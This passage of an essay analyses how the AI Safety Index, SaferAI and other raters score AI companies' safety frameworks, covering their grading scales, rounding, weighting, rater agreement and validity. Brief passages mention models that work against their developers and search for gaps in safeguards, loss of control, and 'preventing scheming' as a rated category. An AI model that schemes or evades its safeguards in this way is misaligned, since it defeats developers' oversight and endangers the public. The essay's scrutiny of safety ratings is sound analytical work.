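Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring practice. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether each company had carried out its White House commitments, and counted disclosures up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest of the sixteen companies, with 83%, and the average was 53%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The scoring rule gives a zero both to companies with no security and to companies with excellent security that they don't disclose, so the scores don't establish that the eleven left their weights unprotected. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to disclose their defences, since a detailed account could help a thief. The zeros do show that the public could not confirm that these companies had kept this commitment, more than a year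 after most of them made it.

A "yes" is also easier to interpret on some questions than on others. A company's published report on its model's limits is itself the evidence, and anyone can read it, but readers have only the company's word that it runs a programme against insider threats. Wang and colleagues' total combines both kinds of answer. It is best read as a measure of disclosed practice in 2024, and it is a poor guide to the same companies now, since they have rewritten their policies and released several generations of models in the two years since.

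In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies followed the practices to varying degrees. The researchers called for better documentation and stronger controls in several areas, including risk assessment and the management of models after release.

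eWeek's summary gives no scores or ranking. The list probably comes from a set of risk-management standards for general-purpose models that a Berkeley group maintains, an earlier version of which the group tried out on existing models. A comparison of that kind could cover both policy and practice, depending on what the assessors accepted as proof. The call for better documentation suggests that they, too, often had to rely on what the companies had written down.

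### A panel of experts

The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* has the widest range of evidence. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu). The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI does not score Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai because they have no published framework, but it does score companies the institute leaves out, such as Nvidia and Cohere.

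The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, policies, benchmark results and interviews with company leaders. They preferred the companies' own documents to secondary reports, but used investigative journalism for practices that the companies had not disclosed. Some of the material came from other raters, so the ratings are not fully independent of one another. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the section on safety frameworks and shared its evidence, and another section drew on AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research.

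The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about practices that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and their own staff's use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets covering 37 indicators in six domains and sent them to seven reviewers. The panel includes machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and governance specialists, such as Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Two reviewers could therefore give a company the same C for different reasons, one focusing on who can halt a release and the other on the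 quality of the threat models.

The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point. It then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. For example, if three reviewers gave a company B, C+ and C for its safety framework, the grades would convert to 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, and the domain score would be 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of the result, however many indicators it contains.

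| Company | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The institute's scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give OpenAI a C, but the results chapter of the index gives it a C+. The C looks right, because the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 got a C+ even though it is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). Under that rule, OpenAI's 2.28 falls short of a C+. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition, so a drop of 0.03 lowered its grade from a C+ to a C.

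Changes of that size among the top three companies probably mean nothing, because between the two editions the Future of Life Institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. A company's overall score can also stay steady while its grades in individual areas change. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B in the winter to C+ in the summer, while its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The framework grade rose even though Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment between the editions and several reviewers criticised it for doing so.

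xAI's decline is easier to believe in. Its score almost halved, and its grades for governance and for information sharing fell by a full letter each. Some of the fall in information sharing may reflect the unanswered survey, because answering it is one of the indicators in that domain.

### What the six domains rate

The Safety Frameworks domain is mainly about written commitments. The reviewers praised Anthropic for detailed definitions and thresholds and criticised xAI for not establishing who has the authority to make decisions. But other evidence also affects the grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, partly because they had signed safety commitments and partly because they have dedicated safety teams, which are evidence of practice, though weak. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, got an F.

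For Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute tells its reviewers to grade the tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, not tests they have promised. The reviewers found that no company had tested those models in a human uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model's help. They also found almost no independent review of the companies' own tests. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic because it tested for more kinds of risk and used a wider range of outside testers.

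OpenAI was also the only one of the nine companies to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of new models. The disclosure was unflattering, since the outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Raters need this kind of information about timing to assess enforced practice.

Current Harms, which the institute presents as a domain about outcomes, has nine indicators of several kinds. Four are benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves on a fixed set of test questions. Others concern safeguards, such as watermarks on generated content, and one concerns policy and conduct in military work. The domain captures actual harm mostly through the record of serious incidents. The reviewers gave xAI an F in this domain and cited reports of people using its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. The institute advises readers to treat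 benchmark results as a floor and accepts that the domain probably understates harm. None of the indicators measures the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks are supposed to reduce.

The Governance and Accountability grade combines a company's rules with its conduct. Three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company makes public, how good the policy is, and what happens to employees who speak up. The panel gave Meta a D+. It thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Someone who sees only the grade can't tell whether Meta has a poor policy or a decent one that it undermines.

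The Existential Safety rating covers the danger of losing control of systems at least as capable as people. The reviewers looked at each company's stated strategy, technical research, monitoring of models in internal use and support for outside researchers. No company scored above a D+. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ranked them above the rest mostly for their research. Research is evidence of what a company does, but it may have little bearing on whether the company would hold back a dangerous model.

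Information Sharing has ten indicators and the highest grades, up to a B+ for Anthropic. Several indicators reward openness, such as publishing the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Others record whether the company has signed various codes, how it has lobbied on safety laws, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. That last indicator measures agreement with a policy position more than governance, because a company could take its tests very seriously and still reject the proposal.

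The overall grade combines written commitments, practice and some outcomes. Because the reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the institute can work out how much of Anthropic's 2.66 it earned by writing good policies. eWeek sensibly advises companies that buy AI services to use the index to judge a supplier's governance, not to rank products by safety.

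Even the evidence about practice comes largely from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their individual claims, so its panel has to assume that official reports, such as a system card's account of outside testing, are truthful. The institute also doesn't grade subjects where companies disclose too little to compare, such as the protection of model weights. SaferAI grades what a framework promises about weight security, and Wang and colleagues gave a zero where they found no disclosure. A company that protected its weights well but never mentioned it would therefore gain nothing from any of the three raters.

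### A rubric with adherence in it

Alaga and colleagues designed their 2024 rubric to separate some of the things that an overall grade combines. They grouped its seven criteria under effectiveness, adherence and assurance.

Effectiveness is about whether the framework would work. It includes credibility and robustness. A robust framework would still keep risk acceptable if an assumption proved wrong or circumstances changed.

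Graders judge adherence by feasibility (whether the commitments are realistic for the company), compliance (whether named people are responsible for the commitments and have reason to carry them out) and empowerment (whether those people have enough resources and independence to do so). They judge assurance, which concerns what outsiders can find out, by the transparency of the framework and the amount of external scrutiny.

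On this rubric, Harrow, an invented developer with an excellent policy, could earn an A for credibility but a D for compliance because it skipped tests. Quill, the other invented developer, would get the reverse because it faithfully ran a useless test. Averaging the grades would make the two look equally mediocre. From separate grades, Harrow's board would see that the company needed discipline, and Quill's board would see that it needed a better test.

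The grades can only be as good as the graders' information, though. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade a framework. In a survey, experts read the framework and grade it independently. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts grades it, sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and grades it again. In an audit, an independent body examines the company with access the public doesn't have.

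A survey is the cheapest method, and the *AI Safety Index* is close to being one, though it has better evidence than most. A Delphi study can remove disagreements that arise when experts misread a clause or overlook a document, but it produces no new facts about the company. Experts who have only the published framework can judge its credibility fairly well, because they can check its argument for gaps. They are mostly guessing when they grade empowerment, because they can rarely tell from a policy whether the person in charge of safety has ever prevailed in a disagreement with the head of product. Of the three methods, only an audit could have found Harrow's four missing tests.

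| Rating | Evidence used | Scale | Weights | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | The text of twelve safety frameworks | Seven steps from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria | Fixed for every criterion; four equal dimensions | Written commitments |
| Wang and colleagues | Sixteen companies' public disclosures to the end of 2024 | Yes or no on 30 indicators | One point for each yes | Practice, as far as companies disclose it |
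| Future of Life Institute | Public sources to 3 June 2026; survey answers from five of nine companies | Letter grades in six domains | Reviewers weigh the indicators themselves; six equal domains | Written commitments, disclosed practice and some outcomes |
| Alaga and colleagues | Depends on the method: survey, Delphi study or audit | A to F on seven criteria | A separate grade for each criterion | A framework's likely effect, adherence to it, and how far outsiders can check |

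## What letter grades and maturity levels can support

When a panel gives one company a B and another a C, it ranks the two without measuring the distance between them. The Future of Life Institute averages its letter grades by assigning each a number, and those numbers determine how much each step between grades counts. It then uses cut-offs to convert the average back into a letter. A company's final grade depends on the numbers, the cut-offs, the weight of each domain, and who did the grading.

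### Ranks and distances

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether human sensation, such as the loudness of a sound, can be measured. The members argued for seven years and made little progress, mainly because they disagreed about what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that measuring means assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He identified each kind by how much one could change the numbers and still have the scale serve its purpose.

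| Scale | Example | Changes that do no damage | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | More or less; medians |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Equal differences; averages |
| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Twice as much" |

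Letter grades and maturity levels are ordinal. The median is safe to use because the company in the middle of a ranking stays there under any coding that keeps the order. The average isn't safe because it depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. If Elm gets an A and an F in two equally weighted areas, and Hazel gets a C and a D, either company can have the higher average, depending on the coding.

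| Coding of F, D, C, B, A | Elm (A and F) | Hazel (C and D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Both codings are consistent with every grade the panel gave, but they put different firms first. Someone might prefer the lower row because they think going from no safety testing to some matters more than going from good testing to excellent testing. The letters don't specify how much each step is worth, so anyone who averages them has to assume a value for each step.

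On the Future of Life Institute's scale, each step between grades is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, except the step from F to D-, which is worth 0.7. Moving up from an F therefore earns about twice as much credit as any other one-step improvement. That may be sensible, but the values come from American schools and universities and were not chosen for rating AI developers.

SaferAI's percentages involve a similar assumption, since they also assign numbers to ranked categories. Suppose one framework covers a single subject well and omits two others, scoring 75%, 0% and 0%, while another touches on all three, scoring 25%, 25% and 10%. The narrow framework averages 25% and the broad one 20%. If the seven levels were evenly spaced, the broad framework would lead instead, with about 28% to 22%. SaferAI wants finer distinctions near the ends of the scale, which is a reason to have more levels there, but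 it doesn't establish what percentage each level should receive.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises Stevens's principle as a rule to use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate recoding. Many statisticians thought this too strict. In 1953 the psychologist Frederic Lord told a story about a professor who sells football shirt numbers from a machine. When the first-year players complain that their numbers are too low, a statistician averages the numbers, although they are only labels, and finds the average too low to be a plausible accident. The calculation is sound because the question is whether the machine gave out those numbers by chance.

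On this view, whether an average is appropriate depends on the question as well as the scale. Averaging each reviewer's grades is a good way to find out whether one marks more harshly than the others, provided all the grades are converted to numbers in the same way. But a customer or regulator who reads a company's average usually wants to know how well the company manages risk. For that purpose, it matters whether another reasonable conversion would change the companies' ranking.

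A rater could also defend the numbers it assigns to grades as a value judgement, declaring that it will reward a move from F to D as much as a move from B to A because that is the behaviour it wants to encourage. The average would then consistently reflect the rater's priorities, which people could debate openly, but it would still not measure how much risk each step removes.

### Where one letter becomes another

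The Future of Life Institute appears to round down, which reproduces all nine overall grades in its summer 2026 scorecard and all eight in its winter 2025 one. Rounding to the nearest value would be just as reasonable but would change six of the nine summer grades.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
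| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the institute's main findings is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If the institute had rounded scores to the nearest value, only Mistral would have failed. The finding may well be right, since scores are low on all three continents, but the number of Fs is poor evidence for it.

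Rounding to the nearest value would also explain OpenAI's stray C+ in the results chapter, but not Anthropic's C+ in the same sentence. OpenAI's C+ is probably left over from the winter edition.

Changes in letter grades can also misrepresent changes in scores. OpenAI's score has fallen by 0.03 since the winter edition, which lowered its grade by one step. Z.ai's grade also fell by one step, though its score fell by 0.24, eight times as much. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but both kept their grades, so the scorecard's trend arrows show a decline for OpenAI but not for Alibaba Cloud.

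A single reviewer could account for a change as small as OpenAI's. If three reviewers graded each of the six domains, and one of them raised one of OpenAI's grades from C+ to B- (0.4 points), OpenAI's overall score would rise by 0.4 ÷ 18, or about 0.02. That would bring it to roughly 2.30, the threshold for getting its C+ back.

The domain letters also hide differences. Alibaba Cloud's published letter is the same as Z.ai's in five domains and better in the sixth, but Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. This can happen because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so one company's F can be almost as high as another's D-. Publishing the domain scores next to the letters would show these differences.

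### How much each part should count

Stelling and colleagues weight their four dimensions equally, which is itself a judgement that all four matter equally. Someone who thinks that safeguards are arbitrary until a company has decided how much risk it will accept might double the weight of risk analysis, while someone who mainly fears that executives will overrule the safety team might double the weight of governance. The table shows how each doubling would affect four of the companies.

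| Dimension with double weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 33.3 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Risk identification | 32.6 | 33.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31.6 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Risk treatment | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Risk governance | 37.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic if either risk identification or risk analysis counts double, and Google DeepMind overtakes Meta if risk treatment does. Raising risk analysis from 25% to about 34% of the total is enough to put OpenAI first. These calculations use dimension scores that the researchers rounded to whole percentages, so they can't establish who leads when the gap is under a point. But whichever dimension is doubled, Anthropic and OpenAI still take the top two places, G42 stays third and Cohere stays last.

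The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to building indices like these, mostly for comparing countries. It covers several sources of weights, including public opinion, experts who divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, and statistical analysis of patterns in the data. It also ranks countries on an index of technological achievement under different weightings, so readers can compare the results.

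Statistical weights would be a poor choice for rating AI developers. Twelve frameworks are too few to give stable patterns, and even a stable pattern wouldn't show which practices prevent harm. Two indicators might correlate only because companies copied the same paragraphs from one another. Expert weights are easier to defend, as long as the experts explain them and somebody checks how much the ranking depends on them.

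### When good disclosure makes up for a missing safeguard

When grades are averaged, a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. On the *AI Safety Index*, a company that raised its Information Sharing grade from D to B would gain two points in that domain, exactly canceling a fall from C to F in Risk Assessment. Its overall score would stay the same even if it had started publishing its chatbot's standing instructions but stopped testing its models for dangerous abilities.

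Letting strength in one safety measure offset weakness in another is reasonable when one can substitute for the other. For example, extensive testing of a company's models by its own staff may reduce the need for testing by outsiders, and vice versa. But disclosure cannot make up for weak security, because it does not stop a thief from copying a model's weights.

The OECD handbook covers alternatives to the plain average, including geometric averaging, which multiplies scores and takes a root, and methods that don't let a high score make up for a low one. Suppose one company scores 90 for disclosure and 10 for safeguards, while another scores 45 for both. The first company ranks higher on the plain average, by 50 to 45. The second ranks higher on the geometric average, by 45 to 30, and under a rule that counts only the lowest score, by 45 to 10.

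Geometric averaging limits how much a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another, but it needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which letter grades don't have. A zero on any item also makes the whole average zero. SaferAI gave so many zeros for individual criteria that a geometric average across all 65 would be useless.

A minimum rule, under which a company's overall grade is its lowest domain grade, suits ranked levels better because it uses only their order. But it assumes that a D in one domain is as bad as a D in another, and it can discard most of the evidence. On the summer 2026 grades, it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. These are the grades for Existential Safety, which is the lowest or joint lowest domain for all nine companies, so the other five domains would not affect the result. Meta would get the same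 grade as Mistral.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, faced the same problem with security. They scored five open-source AI software projects on up to 15 controls, such as access restrictions and vulnerability scanning, using a four-level scale from 0 (absent or weakest) to 3 (strongest). They combined the scores to judge how feasible each of 54 known attack techniques would be. Under their main rule, the weakest mandatory control sets the limit, but where controls can substitute for one another, the strongest one counts.

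To test the rule, they calculated the effect of raising up to eight of each project's controls to the top level. Under the main rule, the total attack score fell by 7% to 18%, depending on the project. When they made every control mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result for all 54 techniques, both before and after the improvements, because each technique depended on at least one control that was still missing. A project would therefore have received no credit for fixing several serious weaknesses. When they instead treated every control as a substitute for the others, the score fell by 10% to 23%, which may give the improvements too much credit.

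The total in this test is itself a sum of ranked levels, so Huang and colleagues treat it only as a rough summary. But the strict rule fails regardless of the sum, because every technique was already at the worst level.

A gate is a compromise between an average and a minimum rule. It requires a few essential practices and lets strength in some of the others offset weakness in the rest. For example, a rater could refuse to give any developer more than a D unless outsiders had tested its current flagship model before release. A gate makes sense if no other practice can replace the one it requires. But the rater has to justify each gate and needs good evidence that a company has met it, because wrongly deciding that it has could raise the grade by several steps. A gate that accepts any outside test would also encourage developers to buy the cheapest one available.

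Another approach compares companies in pairs and counts the areas in which each does better. It uses only the order of the scores, so a large lead in one area can't outweigh several small deficits. Google DeepMind scores higher than G42 on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, although G42 is four points ahead overall because of its governance score. Anthropic and OpenAI tie, with each ahead on two dimensions.

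Paired comparisons don't always produce a ranking. Meta beats Google DeepMind by three to one and Google DeepMind beats G42 by the same margin, yet Meta and G42 tie. With other scores, the comparisons can form a cycle in which every company loses to another.

A rater can avoid all these problems by publishing a profile, meaning a separate grade for each area and no total. A buyer worried about theft of model weights can then look at security, and a regulator can check the one practice its law requires. But a busy reader may not know how to interpret six grades, and journalists are likely to add them up anyway. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend using a composite together with its components, since a simple overall picture may lead politicians to draw simplistic conclusions. The *AI Safety Index* does this for its six domains. SaferAI goes further by publishing every score on every criterion,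 so readers can apply their own weights or gates.

### Whether another rater would give the same score

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which raters working separately give the same score to the same evidence. When it is low, a company's grade depends partly on which raters read its documents.

The simplest measure is the share of scores on which two raters agree exactly. But raters who give mostly zeros will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

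κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the raters are one level apart or three. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, and compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance.

Huang and colleagues had a second assessor independently rescore two of their projects, for a total of 30 control scores. The assessors agreed exactly on 18 of them, or 60%, and were within one level of each other on 29, or 96.7%. Given how often each assessor used each level, they would have agreed exactly on 32% by chance, so plain kappa is:

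κ = (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.41

Kappa rises to 0.58 if the penalty is proportional to the distance, and to 0.73 if it is proportional to the square of the distance. Agreement on the same 30 pairs of scores can therefore look mediocre or good, so a kappa means little unless its author states the weighting. Weighting also has the same problem as averaging, because it requires an assumption about how much worse a two-level disagreement is than a one-level one.

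The assessors disagreed most often when a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone had enforced it. The only disagreement of two levels was about vulnerability scanning in a project called KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. A project's documentation may describe scanning that isn't set up to run automatically on new code. The assessors re-examined each disputed item together and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous. This prevents a project from getting credit for a practice it only describes, though it may underrate one that scans its code without leaving a public record.

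Thirty scores from two projects are a small sample. Even if the scores were independent, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 18 percentage points either way. But the assessors had an unusually easy task, with a fixed list of files to inspect for each control and a short description of each level. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* have to weigh many pages of mixed evidence and choose one letter grade for a company's whole system of governance, so it would be surprising if they agreed more closely than the assessors did.

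Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI reports an agreement statistic for its company grades. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, and Stelling and colleagues report only that their team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Discussion can correct mistakes, but the resulting scores don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a 25% and a 50% isn't always sharp. On many criteria, the difference between those two scores is as large as the difference between a framework that ignores the subject and one that partially addresses it.

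The institute's reviewers disagreed on some questions. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. Reviewers could give quite different grades on the same evidence, depending on whether they treat silence as a failure or as a clean record.

The panel also changes. Eight people graded the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, but by the summer edition two had left and one new reviewer had joined. If the two who left were more lenient than the newcomer, scores could have fallen without any company changing its behaviour. The institute could check this by recalculating both editions using only the six reviewers who graded both. It could also publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

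### When an average is good enough

Stevens thought that averaging ranked data was improper in the strictest sense, but that researchers had often done it to good effect and that outlawing it would probably serve no purpose. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ranks are, so he advised caution, particularly about conclusions. Analysts now apply this caution by running a sensitivity test, in which they change the coding, the weights or the method of combining scores and see which results hold.

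The ranking in the *AI Safety Index* does surprisingly well on such a test. Arrange each company's six domain letters from best to worst:

| Company | Domain letters, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ |
| OpenAI | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D |
| Meta | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F |
| Z.ai | C-, D, D-, F, F, F |
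| xAI | D, D, D-, F, F, F |
| DeepSeek | D-, D-, F, F, F, F |
| Mistral | D-, F, F, F, F, F |

In every column, each company's letter is at least as good as that of the company below it, so with equal weights, any coding that keeps the letters in order produces this ranking. No neighbouring pair in the table has the pattern that allowed Elm and Hazel to change places, where Elm had both the best letter and the worst. This order differs from the published one only for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which are 0.01 apart and too close to rank.

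The order of the top four would also stay mostly the same if the domains were weighted differently. In each domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. The main exception is that OpenAI would come first if Risk Assessment counted for nearly everything, because it scores slightly higher than Anthropic there, although both round to a C+.

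The grades therefore support a claim such as "the panel rated Anthropic above Meta". They don't show that Anthropic is twice as safe, although its score of 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32, because the ratio depends on how the grades are coded. Similarly, a framework with all the best existing practices would score almost three times the median, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but it wouldn't necessarily make a company three times better at managing risk.

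The test with sorted letters also doesn't cover the individual reviewers' grades. Each domain letter is an average of several reviewers' letters, and assigning different numbers to those letters could have changed some of the averages before rounding. Only the Future of Life Institute has the individual grades, so only it can repeat the test from the beginning. It could do so in an afternoon and publish the resulting rankings without revealing any reviewer's grades.

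## Whether the scores measure good governance

The ranking in the *AI Safety Index* holds up under almost any way of converting its letter grades to numbers. But a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy gives the same wrong weight every morning. Psychologists use the term validity for the degree to which evidence supports what people take a score to mean.

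A score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic may be a good measure of how firmly and precisely the company has written down its commitments, even if it doesn't predict whether the company will cause less harm than one with 8%, which is what most readers care about. Stelling and colleagues write that raising the median company to the peer ceiling could make a substantial difference to safety, and they state the assumption that better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

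Researchers usually judge a score's validity by asking whether its criteria cover the subject, whether separate measures of the same thing agree, and whether the score predicts something people care about. A driving test, for example, should include the situations drivers meet, mostly agree with the instructor's opinion of the learner, and pass people who go on to have fewer crashes.

### What the criteria cover

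SaferAI scores how fully a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform. A framework might therefore get full marks even if the process it describes doesn't work.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the frameworks leave out the most important part of the risk. They reviewed five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 for a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes without endorsing each piece. They compare a developer to somebody crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid those she can't detect yet. Most of the frameworks attempt the first task and some make a start on the second, but they largely omit the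 third. None of the five sets out a process for estimating how much risk would remain, from known and unknown dangers, once the safeguards were in place.

They also object that the frameworks make little or no allowance for abilities that tests miss. A test shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, so a developer that treats the result as the model's limit will overlook any ability its testers failed to draw out.

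Collman and colleagues' criticism of frameworks also applies to ratings. SaferAI's criterion for finding new kinds of risk is part of a dimension worth a quarter of the total score, so a company could ignore such risks completely and still score 75% or more. Even full marks on that criterion would only mean that the company had promised to look for them.

How much safer such a company would be depends on how catastrophes come about. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of leading to one over some period. The total risk is about 40%, and a framework that closes nine of the routes cuts it to 5%. But suppose instead that the danger comes from a skilled attacker, or a model working against its developer, searching for any route still open. Closing nine routes may then hardly reduce the risk, because the attacker or model can use the tenth.

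Collman and colleagues say that against an opponent strongly optimised to find gaps, covering 99% of the routes in can mean defending successfully 1% of the time. For superintelligent AI, they call handling "almost all" catastrophic threats a losing condition. Accidents and clumsy misuse are less like this, so a score that adds up the covered routes makes reasonable sense for them. It makes much less sense for a model that is trying to get round its safeguards.

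The usual reply is that criteria borrowed from aviation and nuclear power are the best available, since otherwise each rater would make up its own. Stelling and colleagues add that many of the practices they score had broad support in an earlier survey of experts. Collman and colleagues agree with much of this. They praise nuclear plants for building in layers of redundancy and NASA for publishing numerical estimates of catastrophic failure, and complain that AI developers do neither. SaferAI also includes a numerical risk tolerance in its criteria. The disagreement is mainly about how much credit a partial system deserves.

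It is less clear how well the borrowed criteria fit frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. It points out that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models and that researchers still lack a stable consensus on much of the science. Established safety assessments also start from a product's intended use, which is fairly clear for an insulin pump but not for a model that people use for almost anything. Two of the SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, as did Robert Trager, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so at least some of the raters know about these difficulties.

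Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems where experts have not agreed on an answer from problems where organisations fail to apply a known one. A rating would be more useful if it made the same distinction. SaferAI marks companies down both for lacking an internal audit function, which thousands of other companies have, and for lacking a convincing way to estimate the probability of losing control of a model, which nobody has. Only the lack of an audit function is much evidence of bad governance.

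The *AI Safety Index* draws on more kinds of evidence, but its reviewers also have doubts about coverage. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), one reviewer wrote that developers usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk. The reviewer had very low confidence that developers were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. A reviewer in the 2026 edition thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and never discussed how they chose which risks to test for.

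The six Risk Assessment indicators in that edition also leave out whether a company can contain a model while testing it. They do cover which dangerous abilities the company tests for, how hard its testers try to draw them out, whether it runs human uplift trials, and what part outsiders play.

### Whether the ratings agree

SaferAI gave Meta and Google DeepMind nearly the same score, whereas a July 2025 copy of the AI Lab Watch site gives Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The copy also includes the category scores and weights, so readers can see where the gap comes from.

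| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
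| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

About 70% of the gap comes from testing models and supporting safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for either unless the framework commits to it. The two raters chose to measure different things, so a company can do well on one rating and badly on the other without either rater being wrong.

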